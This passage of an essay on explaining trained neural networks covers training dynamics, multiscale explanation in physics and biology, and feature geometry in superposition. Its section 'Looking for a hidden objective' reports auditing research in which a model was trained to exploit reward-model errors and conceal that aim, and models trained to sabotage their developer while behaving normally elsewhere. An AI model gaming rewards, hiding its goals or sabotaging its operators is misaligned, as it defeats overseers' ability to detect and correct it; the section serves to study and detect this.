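Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented both the spike and the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is too strong if it means that a network can't learn grammar without it, because these networks scored 0.67 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information. The penalty also discourages every head from attending to related words, so the networks may have lacked information as well as specialised heads.

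Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar and made the model much worse overall. Chen and colleagues explain this by proposing that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss had an earlier drop at around step 6,000, which they take as a sign that the network was learning this other strategy. Brief suppression gave the best loss in the table, although the advantage faded with longer training. After prolonged suppression, the spike in syntactic attention never occurred, even after the penalty ended.

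A finished BERT contains only the outcome of this competition, so researchers who studied it alone could find the syntactic heads but would have no reason to suspect that learning them too early had made the model worse.

### Watching circuits and features form

Late in training, the addition network seems to improve suddenly on pairs outside its training set. To find out what happened before this improvement, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage of training and measured how much worse it did on its training pairs.

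For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. Over the next 8,000 or so, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on them. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only towards the end, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The circuit had therefore formed gradually, well before that jump. The researchers could see this only because they had already worked out the mechanism from the final weights.

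Copies of a model saved during training can also rule out a rival explanation. Saphra writes in The Gradient that her co-authors repeatedly trained a text classifier with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped, but the runs in the worse cluster might just have been slow and might have joined the better one later. The researchers looked at copies from several points in training and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, though some other models did move to the better cluster.

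Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed thousands of features at once. They used 32 saved copies of each of two Pythia models, from step 0 to step 143,000, and a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a crosscoder. If hₜ(x) is the activation on input x in the copy from step t, the crosscoder reconstructs it as

ĥₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,ₜ + a constant.

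The amount fᵢ(x) of each feature is the same for all the copies, but each copy has its own direction dᵢ,ₜ for that feature. If a feature is absent from a copy, the sparsity penalty shrinks the length of dᵢ,ₜ almost to zero. This length therefore indicates how strongly feature i is present at step t.

Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Heap and colleagues had found features with plausible labels in random networks. Researchers can use the crosscoder to separate such features from learned ones within a single model.

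Simple features tended to appear before complicated ones. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, which relies on a previous-token head. But across 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between a feature's complexity and when it was strongest was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing.

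Ge and colleagues also traced features that help a model choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first. Later features marked the end of the phrase "near the desk", after which the verb has to agree with "teachers". Different features contributed most to the same task at different times. Biderman and colleagues cite a related finding by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits across training and model sizes. The general mechanism stayed much the same while the components that carried it out changed, so a claim about a specific neuron may no longer be true in the next saved copy of the model.

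These studies don't imply that researchers need to examine every update. Hoogland and colleagues want to concentrate on phase transitions, when structure forms abruptly. They acknowledge that their plan would fail if these transitions are too rare, too frequent to sort through, too large to analyse separately or too isolated to combine into an account of the final model. Ge and colleagues' results are mixed, with some features forming abruptly and others gradually. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the plan, guesses in a comment on it that researchers can understand a structure from the transition itself, without retracing training step by step.

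### Looking for a hidden objective

Most of these networks are small or old, and the researchers controlled their training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different kinds of access help investigators who don't know what is wrong with a modern chatbot.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the chatbot for exploiting 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward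 models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams then had to find out what was wrong. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Hours with someone at work | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
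| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the pre-training sample they received. The teams with sparse autoencoders found them by examining features that became active on suspicious prompts and the training texts that activated those features most. Team 3, which had the model's weights but never used them, got the model to mention reward models and eventually searched the data by keyword.

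The training data helped distinguish between explanations of the same behaviour, so they were evidence of what the model had learned as well as how it had learned it. Team 4 couldn't rule out from conversation alone that developers had trained each odd habit separately. The training data would have counted against this, because they contained no demonstrations of some of the habits.

The game doesn't show that the weights alone would have been insufficient, because no team had the weights without the data, and Team 4 had neither. The information was also in the model, which could list all 52 errors when asked about the fictional Oxford study that described them. Marks and colleagues admit that the game favoured teams with data, since the documents stated the key facts outright, whereas an objective that arose from many small influences would leave no such document.

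Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model with its data sets (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Researchers outside Anthropic could use it to run the missing comparison, with one group receiving only the weights. In 2026 Anthropic set up another blind game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. These models misbehave when used inside Anthropic but generally behave normally elsewhere, so investigators who test them only on ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem.

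### Predicting a change of character

When no single document is responsible for a behaviour, researchers can try to measure the influence of a whole data set. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector for a trait such as flattery is a difference between two averages:

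v = (average activation for flattering responses) − (average activation for responses without flattery).

Subtracting a multiple of the flattery direction v from the activations makes the model less flattering without retraining. Runjin Chen and colleagues also use such vectors to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's character. They compare the responses in the fine-tuning data with the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the responses in the data lie further along v than the model's own, fine-tuning on them should make the model more flattering.

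The prediction requires both the model's internals, to find the vector that represents flattery in that particular model, and the training responses, to estimate what the model will learn next. It supports Biderman and colleagues' hope of forecasting the results of training. But it is about weights that don't exist yet, so someone who thinks that the weights explain a finished network's behaviour can accept it.

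### Whether tests on the finished network would have been enough

People who think the weights are enough to explain a network can argue that better experiments on the finished networks would have settled the disputed cases. They are partly right about the class-selective neurons. In 2018, before anyone had traced these neurons to early training, Ari Morcos and others reported that they could be removed from finished networks with little harm.

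The ablation results were not all consistent, however. A study that removed neurons cumulatively had suggested that selectivity was useful. Leavitt and Morcos note that ablation can miss a function that several neurons share, much as GPT-2's backup heads masked the loss of its name-mover heads.

Ablation can also make a vestigial structure look essential. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a structure may be so entangled with the rest of the network that the network can't recover from its removal. Suppose an early head adds a signal s to the residual stream, which was useful at the start of training, and a later head has since learned to subtract it. Together they contribute s − s = 0. If a researcher ablates only the early head, the later one still contributes −s, so the output is wrong and the early head seems important.

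Ablating both heads would reveal the mistake, so a researcher could in principle find it from the final weights alone. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs to test, and the cancelling could involve more than two heads. A copy of the model saved before the later head learned to subtract s would shorten the search by showing the researcher where to look.

Experiments on training have a different weakness. A network trained without selective neurons, or without syntactic attention, has different weights from the original and may do the task in another way. Even if it performs well, the original network may still rely on selective neurons or syntactic attention.

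Leavitt and Morcos's experiment shows that networks can learn to classify images with much less selectivity. Chen and colleagues found that BERT learns less grammar when its syntactic attention is suppressed. Neither experiment establishes whether an ordinary BERT uses its syntactic heads on a given sentence. That is part of the output question, and researchers have to answer it by testing the network they want to explain.

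Other claims are about the network's past, so tests on the finished network can't be enough to establish them. One is that a neuron is a vestige of earlier training. If an exact copy of Ranadive and colleagues' classifier arose by chance, the same neurons would be just as dispensable, but they wouldn't be left over from anything. Another such claim is Saphra's, that some classifiers became trapped during training.

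Researchers can use training history only if developers have kept and released it. Saphra writes that repeating an analysis on copies of a model saved during training takes very little extra effort. That claim is reasonable for models such as Pythia, whose developers have published many such copies. But she told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give some access to a commercial model's internals rarely provide copies from during training. Outsiders see more than one training run of a large model even less often, so they usually can't check whether a structure and a behaviour appear together across runs.

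## Multiscale explanation in physics and biology

Physicists and biologists can know a great deal about the parts of something and still be unable to explain what the whole does. In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green say they think that many systems need a multiscale explanation, which joins models made for different sizes or time spans because no single model is enough. They reject the idea that a smaller-scale model would always be better if researchers could get one, which they say many people assume. In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam expected scientists gradually to replace theories about large things with theories about their smaller parts, but few philosophers still expect this.

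### The tyranny of scales

In *The Tyranny of Scales*, Batterman (2011) asks how to model a material that behaves very differently at different scales. His standard example is a steel beam.

| Scale | Typical size | What steel consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Under a billionth of a metre | A regular lattice of iron and carbon atoms |
| Intermediate | Around a hundred-thousandth of a metre | Crystal grains, the boundaries between them, small cracks, and phases such as pearlite |
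| Beam | Metres | Apparently uniform metal |

Engineers can calculate how far a beam bends without mentioning atoms or grains. If one end is fixed in a wall and a weight hangs from the other, the free end sinks by

F L³ / (3 E I).

F is the force of the weight, L is the length of the beam, and I depends on the shape and size of its cross-section. Only E, called Young's modulus, describes the steel. It is the force per unit area needed to stretch a material, divided by the fraction by which the material stretches. The theory behind the formula falsely treats steel as uniform at every scale, and we can't calculate E from that theory. Engineers usually measure E by pulling on a sample.

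Physicists can also calculate E from the forces between atoms in a small, perfect piece of crystal, but such a piece contains no grain boundaries or cracks. Batterman and Green say that a model of this kind includes atomic details that don't matter to the beam's behavior and omits the larger structures that do.

A list of every atom's position in the beam would include its cracks, because a crack is a gap between atoms. But a kilogram of steel contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and anyone with the list would still have to find the patterns that affect bending. The argument therefore counts against atomic models of small samples, but not against the view that the atoms determine everything about the beam.

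Stiffness also depends less on a steel's internal structure than strength does. A single crystal of iron is about twice as stiff in some directions as in others, so a beam's stiffness depends on how its grains are oriented. But in most steels the grains point in all directions, so E is about the same from one steel to another. Strength varies severalfold, largely because steels differ in their grains and phases.

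Batterman and Green recommend starting in the middle, as the physicist Julian Schwinger did in a 1969 lecture. Schwinger wanted an intermediate theory that researchers could connect to fundamental physics at one end and to experimental data at the other. The biologist Denis Noble calls this strategy "middle-out". Researchers begin at the scale that interests them, then look for only the smaller-scale details that matter there. Which scale is in the middle depends on the question. Cells, for example, are the intermediate scale in models of the heart but the smallest scale in many models of bone.

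### Homogenisation and a layered material

Homogenisation is a mathematical method for calculating a number such as E from intermediate structure. It replaces a material that varies from place to place with an imaginary uniform material that behaves the same way at large scales. Physicists call the imaginary material's properties effective properties.

Suppose a material is made of flat layers, each 1 unit thick, that alternate between a poor heat conductor with conductivity 1 and a good one with conductivity 9. The heat flowing through a unit of area equals the conductivity times the temperature gradient, which is the change in temperature per unit of distance.

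When heat flows along the layers, every layer has the same gradient. If the gradient is 5, the flow is 5 in the poor conductor and 45 in the good one. The average is 25, so the effective conductivity is 25/5 = 5.

When heat flows across the layers, the same amount must pass through each one. If the overall gradient is again 5, the temperature falls by 10 over each pair of layers. The flow is equal in both layers only if the temperature falls by 9 in the poor conductor and by 1 in the good one, which gives a flow of 1 × 9 = 9 × 1 = 9. The effective conductivity is therefore 9/5 = 1.8.

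If a fraction p of the material has conductivity k₁ and the rest has k₂, the general formulas are

- along the layers: p k₁ + (1 − p) k₂
- across the layers: 1 / (p/k₁ + (1 − p)/k₂)

The ingredients and their proportions are the same in both directions, so the conductivity must also depend on how the ingredients are arranged. Any other arrangement of equal halves gives a value between 1.8 and 5. For instance, if the two conductors form square columns in a checkerboard pattern, the effective conductivity across the columns is 3.

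Batterman and Green use correlation functions to describe how the materials are arranged. The simplest is the probability that a random point lies in the good conductor, which is 0.5 for both layers and checkerboards. A more informative one is the probability that both ends of a randomly placed line lie in the same material. For layers and a line 1 unit long, this probability is 1 if the line runs along the layers and 0 if it runs straight across them.

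Researchers need a representative sample of a material to find its effective properties. The engineer Rodney Hill gave the classic definition of such a representative volume in 1963. Its structure is typical of the whole material, and it contains enough pieces of each ingredient that conditions at its surface hardly affect the result. A block with three layers has too few. Its conductivity across the layers is 1.42 if the outer layers are poor conductors and 2.45 if they are good ones. With 101 layers, the two values are 1.79 and 1.81, so it hardly matters where the block is cut. The volume must also be much smaller than the whole object, so that engineers can treat it as a single point.

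Arrangement matters in bone too. Doctors commonly assess bones by their density, but Batterman and Green report that much of the rise in fracture risk with age is independent of density. The ends of long bones contain spongy bone, a network of thin struts. If two people's bones were equally dense, the person with the more open network would still be more likely to break one.

Predicting a material's behaviour from its smallest parts sometimes works. Batterman and Green cite a study that predicted the stiffness of bone from its basic constituents in five rounds of homogenisation. Fractures are harder to predict because they also depend on features larger than these constituents, such as tiny cracks and the thickness of the bone's hard outer shell.

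### Renormalisation and universality

Some systems have no representative volume because they contain structures of every size. A standard example is a magnet near its critical temperature. Physicists model it as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts the alignment. Above the critical temperature, up and down spins balance. Below it, most spins point the same way and the whole grid is magnetic. At the critical temperature, patches of aligned spins range from a few spins to the width of the grid.

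Physicists handle such cases with a method called the renormalisation group. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a simple version that comes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of four spins.
2. Replace each block with one spin that points the way most of the four do, choosing at random if there is a tie.
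3. Shrink the new grid until its spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Repeat.

Each round removes three-quarters of the spins and halves the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to align. If this distance starts at 8 spaces, it falls to 4, 2 and 1. On an infinite grid at the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite, so halving it leaves it infinite. After enough rounds, that grid reaches a fixed point, a state whose statistics don't change with further rounds. All the systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class.

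Coins and dice are a simpler example of how repeated rounds can remove details. Suppose a coin scores +1 or −1, and we shift and rescale the numbers on a die so that they have the same average and spread as the coin's. In each round, we add two independent results and divide by √2, which keeps the spread the same. Excess kurtosis measures one way a distribution differs from a bell curve, for which it is zero. It starts at −2 for the coin and −1.27 for the die, and it halves in every round. After ten rounds it is about −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die. The bell curve is the fixed point, where the number of sides on the original object no longer matters.

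Very different materials can belong to one universality class. Just below the critical temperature T꜀, the magnetisation M of certain magnets follows the law

M ∝ (T꜀ − T)^β,

with β about 0.33. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law with the same exponent, in carbon dioxide as well as in water. The critical temperatures themselves differ from one substance to another because they depend on the molecules. So the same molecular details are irrelevant to the exponent and relevant to the temperature.

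### Whether showing irrelevance is explaining

Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that showing which details are irrelevant is itself explanatory. Their main example is a toy fluid called the lattice gas automaton. Its particles move in one of six directions on a hexagonal grid, one step at a time. When particles collide and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles, the smoothed-out motion looks much like that of a real fluid, although no real fluid has particles like these.

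Real fluids and the toy fluid share three features. Particles affect only their near neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. On the usual view, the toy fluid helps explain real ones because it represents these features accurately. Batterman and Rice consider this insufficient because it doesn't explain why these features are necessary, why all other details are irrelevant, or why such different fluids share the features. They hold that renormalisation explains all of this, and call a model that explains in this way a minimal model.

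They treat Ronald Fisher's explanation of sex ratios as another minimal model. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies when females are scarce. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the ratio settles at one to one, whatever the species and its mating habits.

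Povich objects that renormalisation shows only that the other details are irrelevant, not why. The cerebellum, for example, appears to be irrelevant to consciousness despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't explain why. He admits that the distinction between showing that details are irrelevant and explaining why is blurry for the lattice gas. It is also blurry for the coin and the die, where the halving follows from general rules for adding independent numbers. Those rules seem to explain why the original shape stops mattering.

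Povich also objects that Batterman and Rice's questions don't need answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round and their other properties make no difference. We can accept this explanation without knowing why colour doesn't affect rolling, or why such different things are all round. If explanations also had to explain every feature they cite, there would always be something further to explain. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, likewise denies that the shared features need an explanation of their own. He adds that Batterman and Rice can't account for an asymmetry, presumably that the toy fluid helps to explain water but not vice versa.

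Povich's own view is that an explanation identifies what a phenomenon depends on, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the molecules in liquid crystals are often rod-shaped, which makes some directions special, and the standard equations for fluids don't describe them without additions. On this view, renormalisation is a method for discovering what a phenomenon depends on, and need not be a separate kind of explanation.

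Povich's explanation of rolling also includes the claim that the other properties are irrelevant. It could hardly omit this, because the question is why different things behave alike. He denies only that the explanation has to include the reasons for their irrelevance. Batterman and others have treated explanations of this type as non-causal, but Sullivan (2019) disputes this.

### Forces and boundaries in the embryo

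The grains in a steel beam normally stay as they are when the beam bends a little, but cells in an embryo divide, move and change shape in response to the forces around them. In *Biology meets Physics*, Green and Batterman (2016) argue that models of morphogenesis, the process by which an embryo acquires its form, depend on one another across scales, so biologists can neither derive the larger-scale models from the smaller-scale ones nor treat them as independent.

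Knowing which molecules produce the forces in a tissue is not enough to predict its shape, partly because the shape also depends on mechanical conditions at the tissue's edges. Biologists can model a sheet of cells as a continuous material, with a Young's modulus as for steel, and calculate how it will fold or flow from the forces the cells exert and these boundary conditions. If a neighbouring tissue holds an edge in place, the sheet may buckle, whereas with a free edge the same forces might only make it shrink.

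Boundary conditions may also explain why embryos reliably form the same structures even though molecular events vary at random from cell to cell. Organoids, small organ-like tissues grown in the laboratory, vary much more in size and shape. *Geometric mechanogenomics* attributes this partly to organoids lacking the surroundings that restrict where cells in an embryo divide, move and exert force.

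Forces on a tissue can change which genes are active. In 2003, the biophysicist Emmanuel Farge gently squeezed fruit fly embryos, and the gene twist, normally active along the belly side at that stage, became active all the way around. Anyone who studied the gene's regulation only in undisturbed embryos could have missed the influence of force.

Gross and Green (2017) claim that properties of a whole living system constrain the smaller processes within it. The heartbeat is a familiar example. Charged atoms flowing through open channels in a heart cell's membrane change the cell's voltage, which in turn determines which channels open. This feedback produces a rhythm that no single channel has.

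None of this requires forces that bypass molecules. Squeezing an embryo affects a gene only through molecules in its cells, and a cell's voltage acts on each channel directly. *Roadmap for the multiscale coupling of biochemical and mechanical signals during development* cautiously says that if mechanical processes among many cells shape organs and don't reduce to molecular regulation, studying molecules and single cells won't be enough. Molecules would still matter, but more for making the process reliable than for encoding the final shape.

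### Nested mechanisms

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation can accept most of these findings. Craver's main example is spatial memory, which he describes as a series of nested mechanisms. As a mouse learns to find a hidden platform in a pool of water, its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the surroundings. Forming the map involves strengthening synapses, the connections between neurons. A synapse becomes stronger when NMDA receptors, molecules in the receiving neuron's membrane, let calcium in. They do this when a signal arrives while that neuron is already active.

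Each of these processes is a working part of the one before it. Craver defines a lower level by this relation rather than by size. Researchers test such a relation by intervening on the part and observing the whole, or the reverse. In the 1980s, for example, they found that rats learned the task poorly when a drug blocked their NMDA receptors.

Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, define a mechanism independently of the size of its parts, and they find mechanisms at every scale of the brain. In one of their examples, a bundle of fibres helps people learn words by carrying information between two language areas. This explanation assumes that some smaller-scale account of how neurons encode and transmit signals exists, but it doesn't have to include that account.

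Mechanists can also reply to the argument from arrangement that arrangement is part of a mechanistic explanation. Bassett and Bertolero compare the brain to a dirt bike, in which a chain connects a front sprocket to a back one. That connection is as much a part of the explanation of how the bike moves as the sprockets are. Similarly, the direction of the layers is part of the layered material's organisation, and the tissue that holds the edge of a sheet of cells is part of the mechanism's context. A mechanistic explanation that left these out would be poor by mechanists' own standards.

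This reply rebuts the charge that mechanists can cite only lists of parts. But mechanists who give it concede much of what Batterman and Green want, since researchers have to study the larger scale to discover the organisation. The reply also doesn't cover everything. Povich thinks Batterman and Rice are probably right that mechanistic accounts can't explain why minimal models are explanatory. A mechanistic account describes how one system works, whereas universality is a fact about many systems with different mechanisms.

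It can also be hard to separate a mechanism from its context. If a neighbouring tissue only holds an edge still, an explanation need only mention that it does. But if the cells push on their neighbour and it stiffens and pushes back harder, the neighbour helps produce the final shape, and treating it as background would be arbitrary. Craver and Kaplan defend the view that what a complete explanation must include depends on the fact to be explained. By that standard, an account of the final shape would have to include how the neighbour responds.

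### When one scale can stay fixed

In a material, researchers can usually explain large-scale behaviour while holding the small structure fixed if a representative volume exists. In a process, they usually need one scale to change much faster than the other. Lesne, in *Multiscale analysis of biological functions*, writes the general case as two equations:

ε dx/dt = f(x, Y)

dY/dt = g(x, Y)

Here x is the fast quantity, Y is the slow one, and ε is a small number that makes x fast. Researchers first hold Y fixed and find the value X(Y) at which x settles. They then put this value into the equation for Y:

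dY/dt = g(X(Y), Y).

The fast quantity x has disappeared, so we no longer need to know its starting value. This is an approximate case of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, because given Y, the earlier values of x make almost no difference to how Y changes next.

The approximation can fail when ε is too large. Let f = Y − x and g = −x. With Y held fixed, x settles at Y, so the slow equation becomes dY/dt = −Y, which predicts that Y decays smoothly at a rate of 1. If ε is 0.01, the exact rate is 1.01 after a brief initial period, so the approximation is excellent. If ε is 1, x lags too far behind Y, and the exact solution oscillates around zero as it decays, which the approximation doesn't predict.

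The method also requires x to settle at only one value for each value of Y. Below its critical temperature, a magnet with no outside field can have most of its spins up or most of them down. The temperature is the same in either case, so explaining why a particular magnet points up has to involve its past.

Biochemists can approximate the speed of an enzyme reaction from the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, because the amount of enzyme bound to that substance settles quickly. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, similarly assume that molecular-scale distortions relax almost at once, according to Physics Today's *Multiscale modeling beyond equilibrium*. The article adds that some materials, including some that are soft but tough, don't fit such classical descriptions. For these materials, researchers have to model the large and small scales at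 the same time.

Signs that researchers can't hold a scale fixed include a measured property that keeps changing as the sample gets larger, or one that depends on how they grip the sample's surface. Fractures can cause this. TU Delft's *Key concepts*, part of an online textbook, explains that a rock sample with a large fracture is no longer statistically uniform, though engineers can sometimes move to a larger scale and treat a whole network of fractures as the structure. At a critical point, moving to a larger scale doesn't help, because correlations exist at all scales. In that case, Lesne recommends renormalisation, which uses the relation between one scale and the next.

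Feedback is a more common problem in living things. *The Mechanics of Building Functional Organs* describes how an organ's geometry affects the behaviour of the cells that build it, and warns that such loops make it very hard to infer what causes what. A telling sign of feedback is that a change imposed on the whole alters the parts, as when Farge's squeezing switched on a gene.

Even when there is feedback between scales, one scale can sometimes be held fixed. The engineer Mihajlo Mesarovic wrote of the "bounded autonomy" of levels in living systems. *The Quest for System-Theoretical Medicine in the COVID-19 Era* explains that the levels are independent of each other only within limits. For example, many genetic mutations, though not all, may leave an organism much the same.

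Whether an explanation can take a structure as given can depend on how long the process lasts. A fall takes about a second, so an engineer predicting whether it will break a hip can treat the struts inside the bone as fixed. Over months and years, cells add bone where it regularly carries a load and remove it where it doesn't. An explanation of the struts' arrangement therefore has to include the loads the bone has carried.

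## Whether trained networks call for multiscale explanation

A network has scales of both size and time. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, most of which belong to its attention heads and MLP layers. Some of the heads make up Wang and colleagues' circuit, which is one part of the model. Features are harder to place between weights and circuits, because a feature is usually a direction across many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. The model computes its next word in a fraction of a second, while training it took many thousands of updates.

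The examples of the steel beam, the layered conductor and the magnet suggest that researchers may need to describe a network's features and circuits as well as its weights, and may be able to ignore much of the detail in the weights. These examples are about size, so they don't bear directly on training, which isn't a larger or smaller part of the finished network. The grains in a beam depend on how the steel cooled, but an engineer who knows the grains can work out how the beam bends without knowing how it cooled.

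Bone is a closer comparison. A network's weights stay fixed while it produces an output, as the struts inside a bone do during a fall. Training explains why the weights have the values they do, just as past loads explain why the struts are arranged as they are.

### Fast activations and slow weights

In Lesne's terms, a network's activations h are fast and its weights θ are slow:

h = f(x, θ)

new θ = θ − η · (slope of the loss on the current batch)

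Here f is the forward pass, one run of the network on an input x, and η is the step size. A network's weights stop changing once training ends, so treating them as fixed is exact, whereas the comparable assumption in biology is usually an approximation.

During training, the random choice of examples is fast too. If the steps are small, the weights hardly move while the computer works through many batches, and the differences between batches average out. The weights then roughly follow

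dθ/dt = −(slope of the average loss over the training distribution).

This equation no longer includes the individual batches. Where it holds, an explanation of the weights can mention the training distribution and leave out the order of the examples.

The equation fails when the steps are too large. Suppose the loss is ½sθ², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. Each update then multiplies θ by 1 − ηs. If ηs is 0.1, θ shrinks smoothly by 10% a step. If ηs is 1.9, θ jumps from one side of zero to the other as it shrinks. If ηs is above 2, the jumps grow.

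Real training often reaches this limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used the whole data set for every update. The sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and others found that the average path of the weights still follows a smooth equation if the equation includes a penalty on curvature. The form and strength of the penalty depend on the optimiser's settings, so even this simplified account of training has to include the optimiser as well as the data.

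Researchers also can't treat the weights as fixed when they explain changes in a system that keeps learning after release. Training can have several possible end points, and the starting weights then help explain which one a network reached.

### Five features in two dimensions

In one small experiment, researchers could both read a network's structure from its weights and trace it to a single property of the data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct the original:

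h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and the i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with errors in some features weighted more heavily than others.

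With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on the sparsity. The last column of the table follows from S by simple probability.

| Sparsity | What the network learned | Inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features at right angles, the other three missing | 100% |
| 80% | The four most important features in two opposite pairs, the fifth missing | 26% |
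| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon | 8% |

Features interfere with each other when their directions aren't at right angles. If five features are represented by arrows of length 1 arranged in a pentagon, an active feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the reconstruction of each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. If it is the only active feature, ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31 but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. If all five features equal 1, the arrows cancel, and the network produces the same output as when no features are active. A pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features are seldom active together.

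The trade-off is easy to calculate for two equally important features that share one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network stores one feature and always guesses the average for the other, its expected loss is the variance of the missing feature:

p/3 − p²/4.

The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. With no bias, it reconstructs either feature perfectly when the other is zero. When both are active, it gets each of them wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the expected loss is

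p²/3.

When p is 1, storing a single feature is better, with a loss of 0.083 compared with 0.333 for storing both. Storing both is better when p is 0.1, since the loss is then 0.003 rather than 0.031. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, a sparsity of about 43%. Elhage and colleagues call such a switch a phase change because the best arrangement changes abruptly as the sparsity changes smoothly, and their trained networks also switched abruptly.

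Anyone with the finished network can find the pentagon by computing WᵀW, the table of dot products between the features' directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) presents a way to classify such arrangements from such matrices. For the pentagon, WᵀW has two nonzero eigenvalues, both 2.5, and each feature takes up 1/2.5, or 0.4, of a dimension. The calculation doesn't use the sparsity of the data.

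The pentagon helps answer the computation question, and sparsity helps answer the tendency question. Sparsity also helps explain how well the network performs, but in this case the sparsity of its current inputs matters, not that of its training inputs. A pentagon network trained only on sparse inputs would still reconstruct dense ones badly.

Sparsity doesn't explain which features are neighbours. Five features can go round a pentagon in 12 orders, and if they are equally important and independent, nothing in the data favours any one order. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a related test on ten models trained from different seeds, each with six classes in two dimensions. Between models, the angles for the same pairs of classes had an average correlation of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in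 pairs, and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. Correlated data can thus explain details that otherwise depend on the seed.

### Geometry from correlations

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes they found were partly specific to their toy model, whose features were mostly independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on real text, where words do not occur independently. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in one of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text.

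They found that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so similar directions let the network use one as evidence for the other. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained it. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they usually accompany. Researchers had already found such circles in language models, and the 2022 account of superposition didn't explain them.

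Besides the data, the number of dimensions and weight decay also affected how the features were arranged. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and directions at right angles to each other when it had 12. In the Wikipedia network, words with related meanings clustered less when it had more dimensions, but the clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay.

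This may be because a penalty on large weights favours an arrangement based on correlations. Giving each of 10,000 words a full-length direction and filtering out the interference requires squared lengths that add up to about 10,000, while storing only the 1,000 strongest patterns of correlation requires a total of 1,000.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a vector according to which words occur near it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The embeddings depend on the matrix

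Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. The main directions of the embeddings are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

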